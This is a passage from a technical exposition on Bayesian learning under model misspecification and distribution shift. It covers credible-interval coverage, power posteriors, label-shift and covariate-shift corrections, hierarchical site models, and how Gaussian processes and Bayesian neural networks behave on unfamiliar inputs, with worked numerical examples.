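| [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.075 | 1.83 | 29 |
| [−1, 1] | 1/3 | 0.298 | 0.33 | 12 |
| [0, 2] | 2x − 2/3 | 0.298 | 3.33 | 2.2 |
| [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 0.075 | 3.83 | 2.2 |

The relation between x and y is the same in every row. On inputs from [0, 1], each observation favours x − 1/6 over 3x − 13/6 by 120 nats on average, if both lines have the residual standard deviation in the table. On inputs from [1, 2], each observation favours 3x − 13/6 by the same amount. Reweighting the training data to resemble the deployment inputs is a way to deliberately change which line the posterior settles on.

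More data make the learner more confident in the wrong line. With inputs from [0, 1], the forecast at x = 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.15 after 10 observations, partly from uncertainty about the line itself. The typical error is about 15 of these standard deviations. It rises to 26 standard deviations after 100 observations, and to 29 once the uncertainty about the line is gone. The correct quadratic model also became more confident as data arrived, but its forecast approached the correct value of 4.

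A held-out test at the training site would give little warning, because the learner predicts a typical error of 0.075 and its errors on new inputs from [0, 1] are typically that size. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, prove that the closest linear model always has this property, which they call reliability. But reliability is an average over the training distribution, so it does not carry over to x = 2.

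Berk also found that when several hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior need not settle down among them. In a simple example from Grünwald and van Ommen, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. Each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 100 nearly a third of the time, and the odds in favour of one hypothesis then exceed 10^60 to one. With more flips, the favoured hypothesis can change. Grünwald and van Ommen connect this to Ziheng Yang's conjecture that the same mechanism explains overconfident posteriors for evolutionary trees.

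### Intervals with the wrong width

People often report a posterior as a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value if someone repeated the study many times.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that a wrong model loses this second meaning. The posterior still approaches a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that fits the data best. That estimate still homes in on the value closest to the truth in KL divergence. The trouble is the width. For a single parameter and n observations,

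posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nV)

actual variance of the estimate ≈ J / (nV²)

Here V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, and J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood across observations. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich variance because its matrix form places J between two copies of the inverse of V. The two variances agree when the model is correct, since J then equals V, but either can be larger when the model is wrong.

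Their example is a learner that estimates a mean and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is actually 3, the interval is a third as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the mean only 49% of the time. If it is actually 1/3, the interval is three times as wide as it should be and almost always contains the mean. Coverage approaches 0 as the actual standard deviation grows and 1 as it shrinks. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that intervals can also be too narrow or too wide in hierarchical models, in which each group, such as a hospital, has parameters drawn from a common distribution.

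For the straight line fitted to x² on [0, 1], the posterior for the slope is too narrow by a factor of 1.25, so its 95% interval contains the best slope in about 88% of large datasets. This flaw is small compared with the error at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Even an interval with perfect coverage would cover the height of the line that best fits the training inputs, so at x = 2 it would still shrink around 1.83.

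### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

In the cases so far, the posterior has at least settled on the closest hypothesis available. Grünwald and van Ommen show that it can fail to do so at practical sample sizes, even in ordinary regression. They note that the theorems guaranteeing concentration need much stronger conditions when the model is misspecified than when it is correct.

In their main experiment, the learner chooses among linear models that use up to 50 input variables, and averages over them. The true relation uses the first four variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1. A fair coin flip determines whether each observation is ordinary, with random inputs and a noisy output, or "easy", with all inputs and the output exactly zero. The models are wrong only in assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. One of the four-variable models still has exactly the right coefficients,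 and the prior gives four-variable models substantial weight.

As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to models with more and more variables. Until about 100 observations, the squared error was about three times that of the best available model. The learner was also overconfident, since its errors were larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but recovery took many more observations when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables instead of 50. With a correct model, the extra variables made no difference. These results suggest that with infinitely many candidate variables, the learner might never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

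The easy points lie exactly on the right line, so it is strange that they do damage. The explanation involves the bound on total log loss, which has a version that holds even for false hypotheses. For any hypothesis h with prior weight w,

learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/w)

A version of this bound for continuous parameters applies to the regression experiment, and the learner satisfies it. For roughly the first 100 observations, the averaged forecasts had a lower total log loss than the best single model, because they were very narrow at the easy inputs, where the output was predictable. No single model could narrow its forecasts only at those inputs, because each assumes constant noise. The models in the average gave worse forecasts at other inputs, which showed up in their squared error.

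Log loss and squared error rank individual linear models in the same order, but this no longer holds for an average of models that resembles none of them. Grünwald and van Ommen show that this kind of failure can occur only when an average of hypotheses can fall outside the hypothesis class. Ordinary regression models meet this condition, since an average of two Gaussian forecasts is generally not Gaussian.

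The experiment drew training and test data from the same mixture, so it involved no shift. The forecasts were nearly right on the easy inputs, so almost all the excess error came from the ordinary ones. At a deployment site with no easy inputs, the average excess error would be about twice as large.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way still needs to be studied. But the effect persisted under several changes to the setup. Scattering the easy points near zero only weakened it, and one standard alternative prior prevented it until they raised the proportion of easy points. Common non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also had serious problems.

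### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair is to make the learner update more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η p(θ)

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior and call η the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.5, each coin flip counts as half a flip.

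Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. It tries a grid of values, from 1 down to 1/256 in these experiments. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the observations so far and scoring it on the next one. The score is the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total score.

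The random draw is important because an averaged forecast can score well even when the hypotheses behind it make different predictions and individually do badly, as they did in the regression experiment. Drawing one hypothesis at a time penalises those differences. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by scoring the averaged forecast, the standard Bayesian approach, but this tended to pick values close to 1 and did not fix the problem.

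With SafeBayes, the learner quickly found the right number of variables. It needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the observations carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating in the model-averaging experiments. In a related example with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4.

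However, a tempered posterior settles on the same hypothesis as an untempered one. Tempering multiplies every log-likelihood difference by η, so the log odds in favour of the closest hypothesis still grow in proportion to the number of observations. A tempered learner fitting lines to x² on [0, 1] still settles on x − 1/6, but more slowly.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that if the posterior concentrates, then as data accumulate, every η in a fixed range above zero leads to practically the same forecasts. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips of the coin, the ordinary forecast is already close to the forecast with η = 0.5 (0.6996 against 0.6992), although tempering makes the posterior about 40% wider. In simulations with η from 0.01 to 100, the choice of η could still matter with 100 observations of a yes-or-no outcome, but its effect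 faded in larger samples, including for a misspecified regression. They conclude that if the closest hypothesis is badly calibrated, tempering will not fix it.

This is consistent with the regression experiments, where the gains came before the sample was large enough for the ordinary posterior to concentrate. But it limits what tempering can do for a deployer with a large dataset, and it makes η hard to choose by predictive accuracy. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that once forecasts stop depending on η, their accuracy gives no information about which value to use.

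Other methods choose η to give the posterior a sensible width. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker's rule, which sets η so that the information the learner should expect to gain matches what it would gain from ordinary updating if the model were true. In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives a formula for η that brings the posterior's variance close to the sandwich variance, and reports that it tends to reduce undercoverage.

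*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that a single power cannot correct every interval at once. In the x² example, the interval for the slope has the right width when η = 7/11, or about 0.64, but the interval for the height of the line at x = 0.5 needs η = 1.

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, suggest a simpler rule. They simulate data from the fitted model, compare the simulations with the real data, and take the smallest η that passes a statistical test. They tried it on a model of how word senses change over time. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard Gaussian linear model, this check cannot distinguish between values of η. Anyone using the rule should first test it on data simulated from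 a model like their own.

### Learners that choose their own training inputs

Some learners create a covariate shift themselves. In Bayesian active learning, the learner picks each training input to maximise the expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ from observing the label. This saves money when each label requires an experiment. But the chosen inputs rarely resemble the ones the model will receive in deployment, and the learner relies on its own model to choose them.

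Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, compared letting a learner choose its training inputs with choosing them at random. In their simplest experiment, the truth was y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus a little noise, and the test inputs were uniform between −4 and 4. The learner chose 10 training inputs, and they repeated the experiment 20 times. When the learner fitted quadratics, which include the truth, its error was about the same as with random inputs, despite the shift between training and test inputs. When it fitted straight lines, active selection did worse than random selection. It was still worse after they added a cubic term to the truth, and its results varied widely between runs.

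An extreme case shows why. A learner that considers only straight lines expects to learn most at the ends of the range, where the plausible lines are farthest apart. Suppose it queries only −4 and 4, in equal numbers. The true curve passes through −15 and 1 at those points, so the learner settles on 2x − 7. This line fits all its data to within the noise, so nothing in the data suggests that the model is wrong. But at x = 0 the line predicts −7, when the true value is 1. Its mean squared error over the test range is 34.1, six times the 5.7 of the best line for that range, 2x − 5/3.

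Tang and colleagues split the test error into three parts. The first is the error of the best available hypothesis, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the distance between that hypothesis and the one the learner found. The third measures whether the two errors tend to add up or cancel out. In the extreme case, the first part is 5.7, the second is 28.4 and the third is zero.

The proposed method scores each candidate input on its expected information, how much it makes the training set resemble the test distribution, and a rough estimate of whether it will help errors cancel. It had the lowest error in the straight-line experiment. Because the third part of the error is always zero for least-squares lines, the improvement there must have come from getting closer to the best line.

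They also tried locating two sound sources from 30 measurements and modelling a drug's concentration from 10 blood samples. In their main comparisons, the new method again had the lowest error in both tasks, even though it produced the largest shift of any method, so error does not depend only on resemblance to the test distribution. But users must tune the method's settings, and Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose them. With some values, the method did worse than random selection. It also requires knowing the test distribution in advance.

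*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that this bias is less severe in models that assume noisier observations.

A system that acts on its forecasts also influences its future data, even if it wasn't designed to choose that data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates a possibly wrong model, and they point out that its actions sometimes never settle down. Suppose treatment A is best under hypothesis 1, but its results fit hypothesis 2 better. Treatment B is best under hypothesis 2, but its results fit hypothesis 1 better. Whenever the learner becomes confident enough in one hypothesis to act on it, the new data start to favour the other.

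## Correcting for a shift that can be described in advance

Before a system goes live, the deployer sometimes knows how the new site will differ from the training conditions. The correction that needs the least information uses only the frequency of each outcome at the new site. Others need a sample of the site's inputs, but not the outcomes for those inputs. A deployer with neither may still have data from several earlier sites and some reason to think the new one will resemble them.

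### When only the outcome frequencies change

Under label shift, p(x | y) stays the same, so it appears in Bayes' rule at both sites:

p_train(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p_train(y)

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p_new(y)

Dividing the second line by the first removes p(x | y), so nobody has to estimate it:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) × p_new(y) / p_train(y)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had a disease, and the model gives a score of 0.30 to a new patient from a clinic where half of patients have it. The score corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The odds of disease before any test were 1/9 in training and are 1 at the clinic, so the patient's odds rise by a factor of nine to 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79. Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but thresholds set on the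 original scores no longer apply, because a score of 0.10 now corresponds to a probability of 0.50.

A Bayesian learner should correct its averaged forecast, not each hypothesis's forecast. Suppose a disease is more common at a clinic than it was in training, and two equally probable hypotheses give a patient there scores of 0.1 and 0.5. The scores average 0.30, which corrects to 0.79. Correcting them separately gives 0.50 and 0.90, which average 0.70. The lower figure omits the evidence that the patient's readings give about which hypothesis is right. When a disease becomes more common, so do the readings that go with it, and this patient's readings go with the disease more strongly under the second hypothesis. Seeing these readings at the clinic therefore raises the odds of that hypothesis from 1 to 2.8, and weighting the corrected scores by those odds gives 0.79 again.

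### Estimating the new frequencies

The formula was already well known when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), extended it to sites where the new frequencies are unknown. Their method starts from the training frequencies and corrects the score of every case at the new site. It averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the frequencies, then repeats the correction with that estimate until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and each round makes the new site's inputs more probable under the model.

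The earlier test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and the training prevalence was 10%. At a new site, 47.5% of people test positive. Successive rounds of EM estimate the prevalence there at 32%, 45%, 49% and then 50%. An older method calculates the prevalence π in one step by solving 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.475. EM has the advantage when the model gives graded scores, because it uses the scores themselves instead of the decisions based on them.

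Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of both classes in three medical datasets, then tested them where the rarer class made up 20% of cases. Using EM, they estimated its share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Using the true frequencies would have added another 0.6 to 3.4 points. On artificial data whose frequencies had not changed, the correction slightly lowered accuracy, so they recommend first testing whether the new frequencies fit the inputs significantly better than the old ones.

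More recent estimators keep the same assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) revises its estimate of the class frequencies after each case, and reports better estimates than maximum-likelihood methods on two standard image datasets. But no estimator can succeed if different frequencies would produce the same inputs. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) therefore requires linear independence, which means that no class's input distribution can be a weighted combination of the others'. For example, if one disease looks like an even mixture of two others, a rise in that disease looks the same as a rise split evenly between the other two.

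The list of classes must also be right. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a case where the new site's labelling standard could not record one of the tumour subtypes. The procedures it tested for estimating frequencies and detecting the mismatch did not reveal the omission, so somebody had to find it in the site's documentation.

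### When more than the frequencies changed

The assumption most likely to fail first is that p(x | y) has stayed the same. Sick patients at a new hospital may be sicker, or the hospital may use a different machine to take readings. Such changes can sometimes be detected from the inputs alone. With the test above, the share of positives must lie between 5% and 90% whatever the prevalence, so a site with 95% positives can't be a case of label shift. But any share within that range fits some prevalence, so the correction will still produce a result when the assumption is false.

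Pham Van and Tran (2026) give an example of each outcome in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They study language models that answer questions using retrieved information, which may contradict what the model learned in training. A separate classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The retrieved information was correct in a quarter of the selector's training examples. In deployment, the user states how often the retrieved information is correct, and the odds correction adjusts the estimated probability of every answer that came from it.

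They first tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built by pairing the same questions with both correct and altered facts from a knowledge graph. Mixing the two versions in different proportions produces exact label shift. When set to the true proportion, the system scored at least as well as the best fixed strategy at every mixture, and up to 26 points better. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the training proportion, where the correction has no effect, the selector's calibration error was 0.03 with one language model and 0.05 with the other.

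ClashEval, an outside benchmark, uses prose passages, and 89% of its records contain an altered passage. With Llama, the weaker of the two models, correcting for the true proportion reduced the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The selector gave answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% of them were right. It had learned from graph facts, and its scores did not mean the same thing for prose, so more than the proportion had changed. The error was still lowest at the true proportion, so the correction moved the scores in the right direction. Pham Van and Tran conclude that the selector needs labelled examples of the new kind.

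Labelled outcomes can also be used to test a correction as they arrive, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) discusses. A simple version takes the probability that the corrected forecast gave to each patient's actual outcome, divides it by the probability from the old forecast, and multiplies these ratios into a running product. For patients who score 0.30, each case of disease multiplies the product by 2.6 and each healthy patient multiplies it by 0.29. If the correction to 0.79 is right, the product should pass 100 after about nine such patients. If the old scores are right, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks. A falling product would show that the correction is making the forecasts worse. A rising product does not prove that the size of the correction is right, because it would also tend to rise if the true prevalence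 were 30% instead of 50%.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the outcome frequencies to change by different amounts in different groups, but assumes that the remaining inputs keep the same distribution within each group and outcome. For example, if a disease has become more common only among older patients, the odds correction still works when applied to each age group separately.

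### Reweighting the training data for new inputs

Covariate shift calls for a different correction, and only when the model is wrong, so that its posterior depends on the training inputs. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gives each training case a weight equal to the ratio of the two input densities:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

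An average over training cases with these weights equals an ordinary average over deployment cases, since multiplying by w(x) cancels p_train(x) and puts p_new(x) in its place. Shimodaira's method therefore chooses the θ that maximises Σ w(x_i) ln p(y_i | x_i, θ). The Bayesian version raises each case's likelihood to the power of its weight:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Π p(y_i | x_i, θ)^w(x_i)

This correction makes the posterior settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth on deployment inputs, whereas tempering with a single power doesn't change where the posterior settles.

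In the earlier example, straight lines are fitted to y = x², with training inputs uniform on [0, 2] and deployment inputs uniform on [1, 2]. The training density is 1/2 and the deployment density is 1, so training cases between 1 and 2 get weight 2 and the rest get weight 0. Weighting changes the fitted line from 2x − 2/3 to 3x − 13/6, and its forecast at x = 2 from 3.33 to 3.83, where the true value is 4. Over the deployment range, the mean squared error falls from 0.089 to 0.0056, a factor of 16.

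The correction discards half the data. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single case dominates. In this example it is n/2. The weighted posterior counts each remaining case twice, as if there were still n cases, so its variance is half what ordinary updating on the remaining cases would give. Rescaling the weights to add up to n_eff corrects the variance exactly in this example and is a reasonable approximation elsewhere.

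A held-out test needs the same weights. On ordinary held-out data from [0, 2], the line that is better for deployment has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the worse line has 0.089, so someone who validated the two models without the weights would choose the wrong one.

### Estimating and limiting the weights

The density ratio is rarely known, but a sample of deployment inputs is enough to estimate it. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) warn against estimating the two densities separately and dividing, because density estimation works poorly with many input variables. One alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 0.9 probability of coming from deployment, that input's weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

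Sugiyama and colleagues instead model the ratio directly as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on deployment inputs. They choose the heights of the bumps to maximise the average log ratio over the deployment inputs, while keeping the average ratio over the training inputs at 1. They choose the width by cross-validation on deployment inputs, so tuning requires no outcomes.

Even perfectly known weights can be too uneven to use. Suppose 5% of 1,000 training patients are over 65, but half of the new clinic's patients are. Each older patient then gets weight 10 and each younger one about 0.53, and the effective sample size is 190. A compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1:

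| λ | Older patients' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 718 |
| 1 (full correction) | 50% | 190 |

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, note that the best power depends on unknowns such as the noise level and how wrong the model is. They average the fits from several powers instead of choosing one. They prove that, in large samples, this predicts as well as the best possible average of those fits when the model is wrong. When the model is correct, a suitable penalty moves nearly all the weight to the uncorrected fit.

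The effective sample shrinks quickly as the shift grows. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) links a smaller effective sample to a larger average squared weight. If a single Gaussian input moves by one standard deviation, the effective size of a large sample falls to 37% of its original size, and if it moves by two, to 1.8%. If ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, it falls to 8%. The density ratio has no upper limit in any of these cases, but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work assumes either a limit or exact knowledge of the ratio.

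### When weighting has no benefit

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that if the model is correct, the true θ is the best hypothesis for any mix of inputs. Weighted and unweighted fits therefore have the same target, and the weights only make the estimate noisier. If the truth in the example above were a straight line plus noise with variance σ², the extra squared error on [1, 2] would average 2σ²/n without weights and 4σ²/n with them.

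Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove the stronger result that, for a broad range of correct models with a fixed number of parameters, no method that lacks deployment outcomes can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They argue that this matters for modern practice because very large models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. Sugiyama and colleagues had already considered the suggestion that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary, and replied that such a model has too much variance, so people choose simpler ones in practice. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) likewise treats misspecification as occurring in practice, including with flexible models.

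A deployer can get some evidence on this by fitting the model both ways. If the model is correct, the two fits should differ only by sampling error. Slopes of 2 and 3 from a large sample, as in the x² example, show that the model is wrong and that the choice of weights matters.

Weighting also requires training cases wherever there will be deployment cases, and with many input variables this is often the first assumption to fail. Suppose deployment inputs are uniform on [1, 3] instead of [1, 2]. Training cases between 1 and 2 now get weight 1, and those below 1 still get 0, but there are no training cases above 2 to reweight. The learner again fits 3x − 13/6, which predicts 6.83 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

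The effective sample size is still n/2, so it does not show that the training data miss half of the deployment inputs. The average training weight, if computed from the true densities, does show this, because it falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of deployment inputs that the training data cover. A method that forces the average weight to equal 1 removes this signal. A deployer using such a method can instead look for deployment inputs that a classifier distinguishes from the training data with near certainty.

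A change in p(y | x) is harder to notice because the weights depend only on inputs and every outcome in the calculation comes from the old site. The failure appears only when outcomes arrive from the new site and the errors on them exceed those in the weighted held-out test.

### A new site from a known family

A hospital group opening its seventh site may not know how that site will differ, but it can see how the first six differ from one another. A hierarchical model can use this information. In a simple version, all sites share the same risk model except for an offset b_j, added to the log odds at site j:

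b_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The learner infers μ and τ along with the six offsets. Its forecast for the seventh site averages over the possible values of b_7. This allows for one kind of conditional shift, in which patients with identical readings can have different risks at different sites.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and each of the six existing sites has enough patients to determine its offset almost exactly. The offset at the new site then has a standard deviation of 0.54, slightly more than τ because six sites leave some uncertainty about μ. For a patient with a central risk estimate of 0.30, one standard deviation either way gives a range of 0.20 to 0.42. A model that ignored site would give almost no uncertainty about this patient's risk. More patients from the same six hospitals would not narrow the range, but more hospitals would help determine μ and τ.

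Outcomes from the new site narrow the uncertainty about its offset faster. After 50 patients with risks near 0.30, the standard deviation of the offset falls to about 0.27. The estimate then gives about three quarters of the weight to the new site's data and the rest to the other hospitals.

The method assumes that the new site belongs to the same family as the others. A rural clinic may not, if all six existing sites are city hospitals. If the assumption failed, early outcomes would imply an offset several times τ away from μ. Before deployment, the group can leave out each hospital in turn, predict its outcomes from the other five and check the calibration. Six sites are few for this check, and they also give only a rough estimate of τ. If the six offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, a conventional 95% interval for τ runs from 0.31 to 1.2, so the prior for τ strongly influences the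 forecast.

### A prior that depends on the new input

Many deployers have data from only one site. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, by Yuli Slavutsky and David Blei, combines its input-dependent prior with artificial environments made from a single training set. For a yes-or-no outcome and a new input x*, the prior multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by

p(y = 1 | x*, θ) × p(y = 0 | x*, θ)

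This has the same effect as adding one imaginary positive case and one imaginary negative case at x*. A hypothesis that gives a probability of 0.5 there is weighted by 0.25, while one that gives 0.99 is weighted by 0.0099. The prior therefore penalises confidence at the new input, whether or not the confidence is justified. The roughly 25-fold difference in weight matters little if the training data have already settled the question, but otherwise it pulls the forecast towards 0.5.

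The prior also adds an imaginary pair of observations at every training input. At the full weight given by Bayes' rule, these would outnumber the real observations two to one, so after a long run of identical flips with 90% heads, the learner's posterior density would peak at 63%. The experiments set the prior's weight with a separate tuning parameter, so the prior's effect depends on that setting as well as on the formula.

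To prepare for unknown shifts, Slavutsky and Blei repeatedly draw small samples from the training set, each of which has a somewhat different mix of inputs by chance. They train a network to produce an approximate posterior for any new input, and penalise it if its performance varies between samples. They prove that with enough draws, at least one sample will probably resemble the deployment inputs, provided the training data cover the regions where those inputs fall.

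The number of samples needed for this guarantee can be very large. In the image experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images had a particular feature, such as blur. The probability that a random sample of 20 training images matches the test proportions is about 1.5 in 10^16. The experiments drew a few hundred samples at most, so the guarantee cannot explain their results.

The method had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments, and the lowest or close to the lowest error on three regression datasets, compared with three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. There is less evidence about the quality of its uncertainty estimates, because the main comparisons on real data measure accuracy and prediction error. In a simulation that removed the middle of the input range from the training data, the method's calibration error was 0.011,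 compared with 0.018 for the best alternative, and both had 90% accuracy.

The assumption most likely to fail is that resampling can imitate the coming shift. A deployer who has some deployment inputs can check this directly by measuring how close the nearest artificial sample is to them. Data from even a few real hospitals can show how p(y | x) differs between them, but resampling one hospital's records cannot, because every artificial environment keeps the same relation between inputs and outcomes.

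## Predicting behaviour on inputs the training data left unconstrained

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that have no counterpart in training. The learner's forecasts for them come from the prior, as they did for the coin that had only ever started heads-up. If a deployer can work out which inputs these are and what the prior implies for them, they can predict much of the learner's behaviour before deployment.

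### Where the likelihood is flat

Divide the learner's parameters into a, which affects the probability of the training data, and b, which does not. The posterior is

p(a, b | D) ∝ p(D | a) p(a) p(b | a)

and dividing by the posterior for a leaves

p(b | a, D) = p(b | a)

The likelihood does not depend on b, so once a is known, the data provide no information about b. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) notes that this holds for every dataset. If a and b are independent under the prior, the posterior for b equals its prior.

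Statisticians call a parameter non-identified if the data alone cannot determine it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cautions that a learner may still learn something about such a parameter, because the prior can link it to others. Suppose a learner has data only from adults. Its prior for a drug's effect in adults, a, is N(0, 1), and it believes that the effect in children, b, differs from a by an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If the data show that a is 2, the forecast for b moves from 0 ± 1.12 to 2 ± 0.5 (mean ± standard deviation). Data from more adults will never reduce the 0.5. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, develop methods that use such links deliberately.

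Training data often leave a combination of parameters unconstrained. Suppose a model forecasts a response as a + b × dose, with independent N(0, 1) priors on a and b, and every training patient received a dose of 1. The data determine a + b, say at 1, but leave a − b at its prior. The forecast for a dose of 3 is a + 3b, which equals 2(a + b) − (a − b). This has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41, however many patients received a dose of 1.

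Distance from the training data does not reliably show which inputs are unconstrained. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a classifier with one input and a threshold between two classes. If the training cases are near the threshold, they locate it, so the classifier also does well on inputs far from them. If they are only at the two extremes, the threshold remains uncertain and the classifier does badly on inputs between them.

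### A Gaussian process far from its data

The return to the prior is easiest to see in a Gaussian process. This is a prior over functions under which the function's heights at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the heights at x and x′. With a prior mean of zero and noise variance σ², the posterior for the height at a new input x* has

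mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the observed outputs, K holds the covariances among the training inputs, and k* holds those between x* and each training input. The common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) fades with distance. Far from the data, k* is therefore close to zero, and only the prior mean and variance remain. For example, a single noiseless observation of 2 gives these forecasts:

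| Distance from the observation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The flat-likelihood rule explains the table. Once the height at the observed input is fixed, the height at x* has no effect on the probability of the observation, so the observation leaves its conditional prior unchanged. As the kernel value between the two inputs approaches zero, that conditional prior approaches the original prior at x*.

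The modeller has to choose how fast the kernel fades. If it fades ten times more slowly, the forecast at distance 3 is 1.91 ± 0.29 instead of 0.02 ± 1.00, yet both kernels fit the single observation equally well. Some kernels do not fade at all. A process with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, which describes straight lines through the origin, extends its fitted line indefinitely. A deployer who expects a Gaussian process to become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs is therefore relying on the choice of kernel.

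### One weight on an input that was always zero

Neural networks usually have priors on their weights, which makes it harder to tell what they will predict on unfamiliar inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) works out these predictions for a common case. Its first example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero.

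Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corner pixels are zero in every training image, so their weights don't affect the training predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and each network sampled from the posterior has a value drawn at random from that prior. The MAP estimate instead takes the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior. If noise later brightens the corners, this changes the first-layer sums by random amounts in the sampled networks but has no effect on them in the MAP network.

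Consider one such weight w with prior N(0, 1), on an input that was always 0 in training and is 3 in deployment. The product 3w has distribution N(0, 9). Many networks then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Over the posterior, the unit's output has

mean = 3/√(2π) = 1.20

variance = 9/2 − 1.20² = 3.07, so the standard deviation is 1.75

The MAP output is 0, while the mean output across sampled networks is 1.20. Sampling more networks only estimates that mean more precisely, so the difference remains. With 100 such inputs, all equal to 3, the mean rises to 12.0 and the standard deviation to 17.5, which can outweigh the signal from the pixels that contain the digit.

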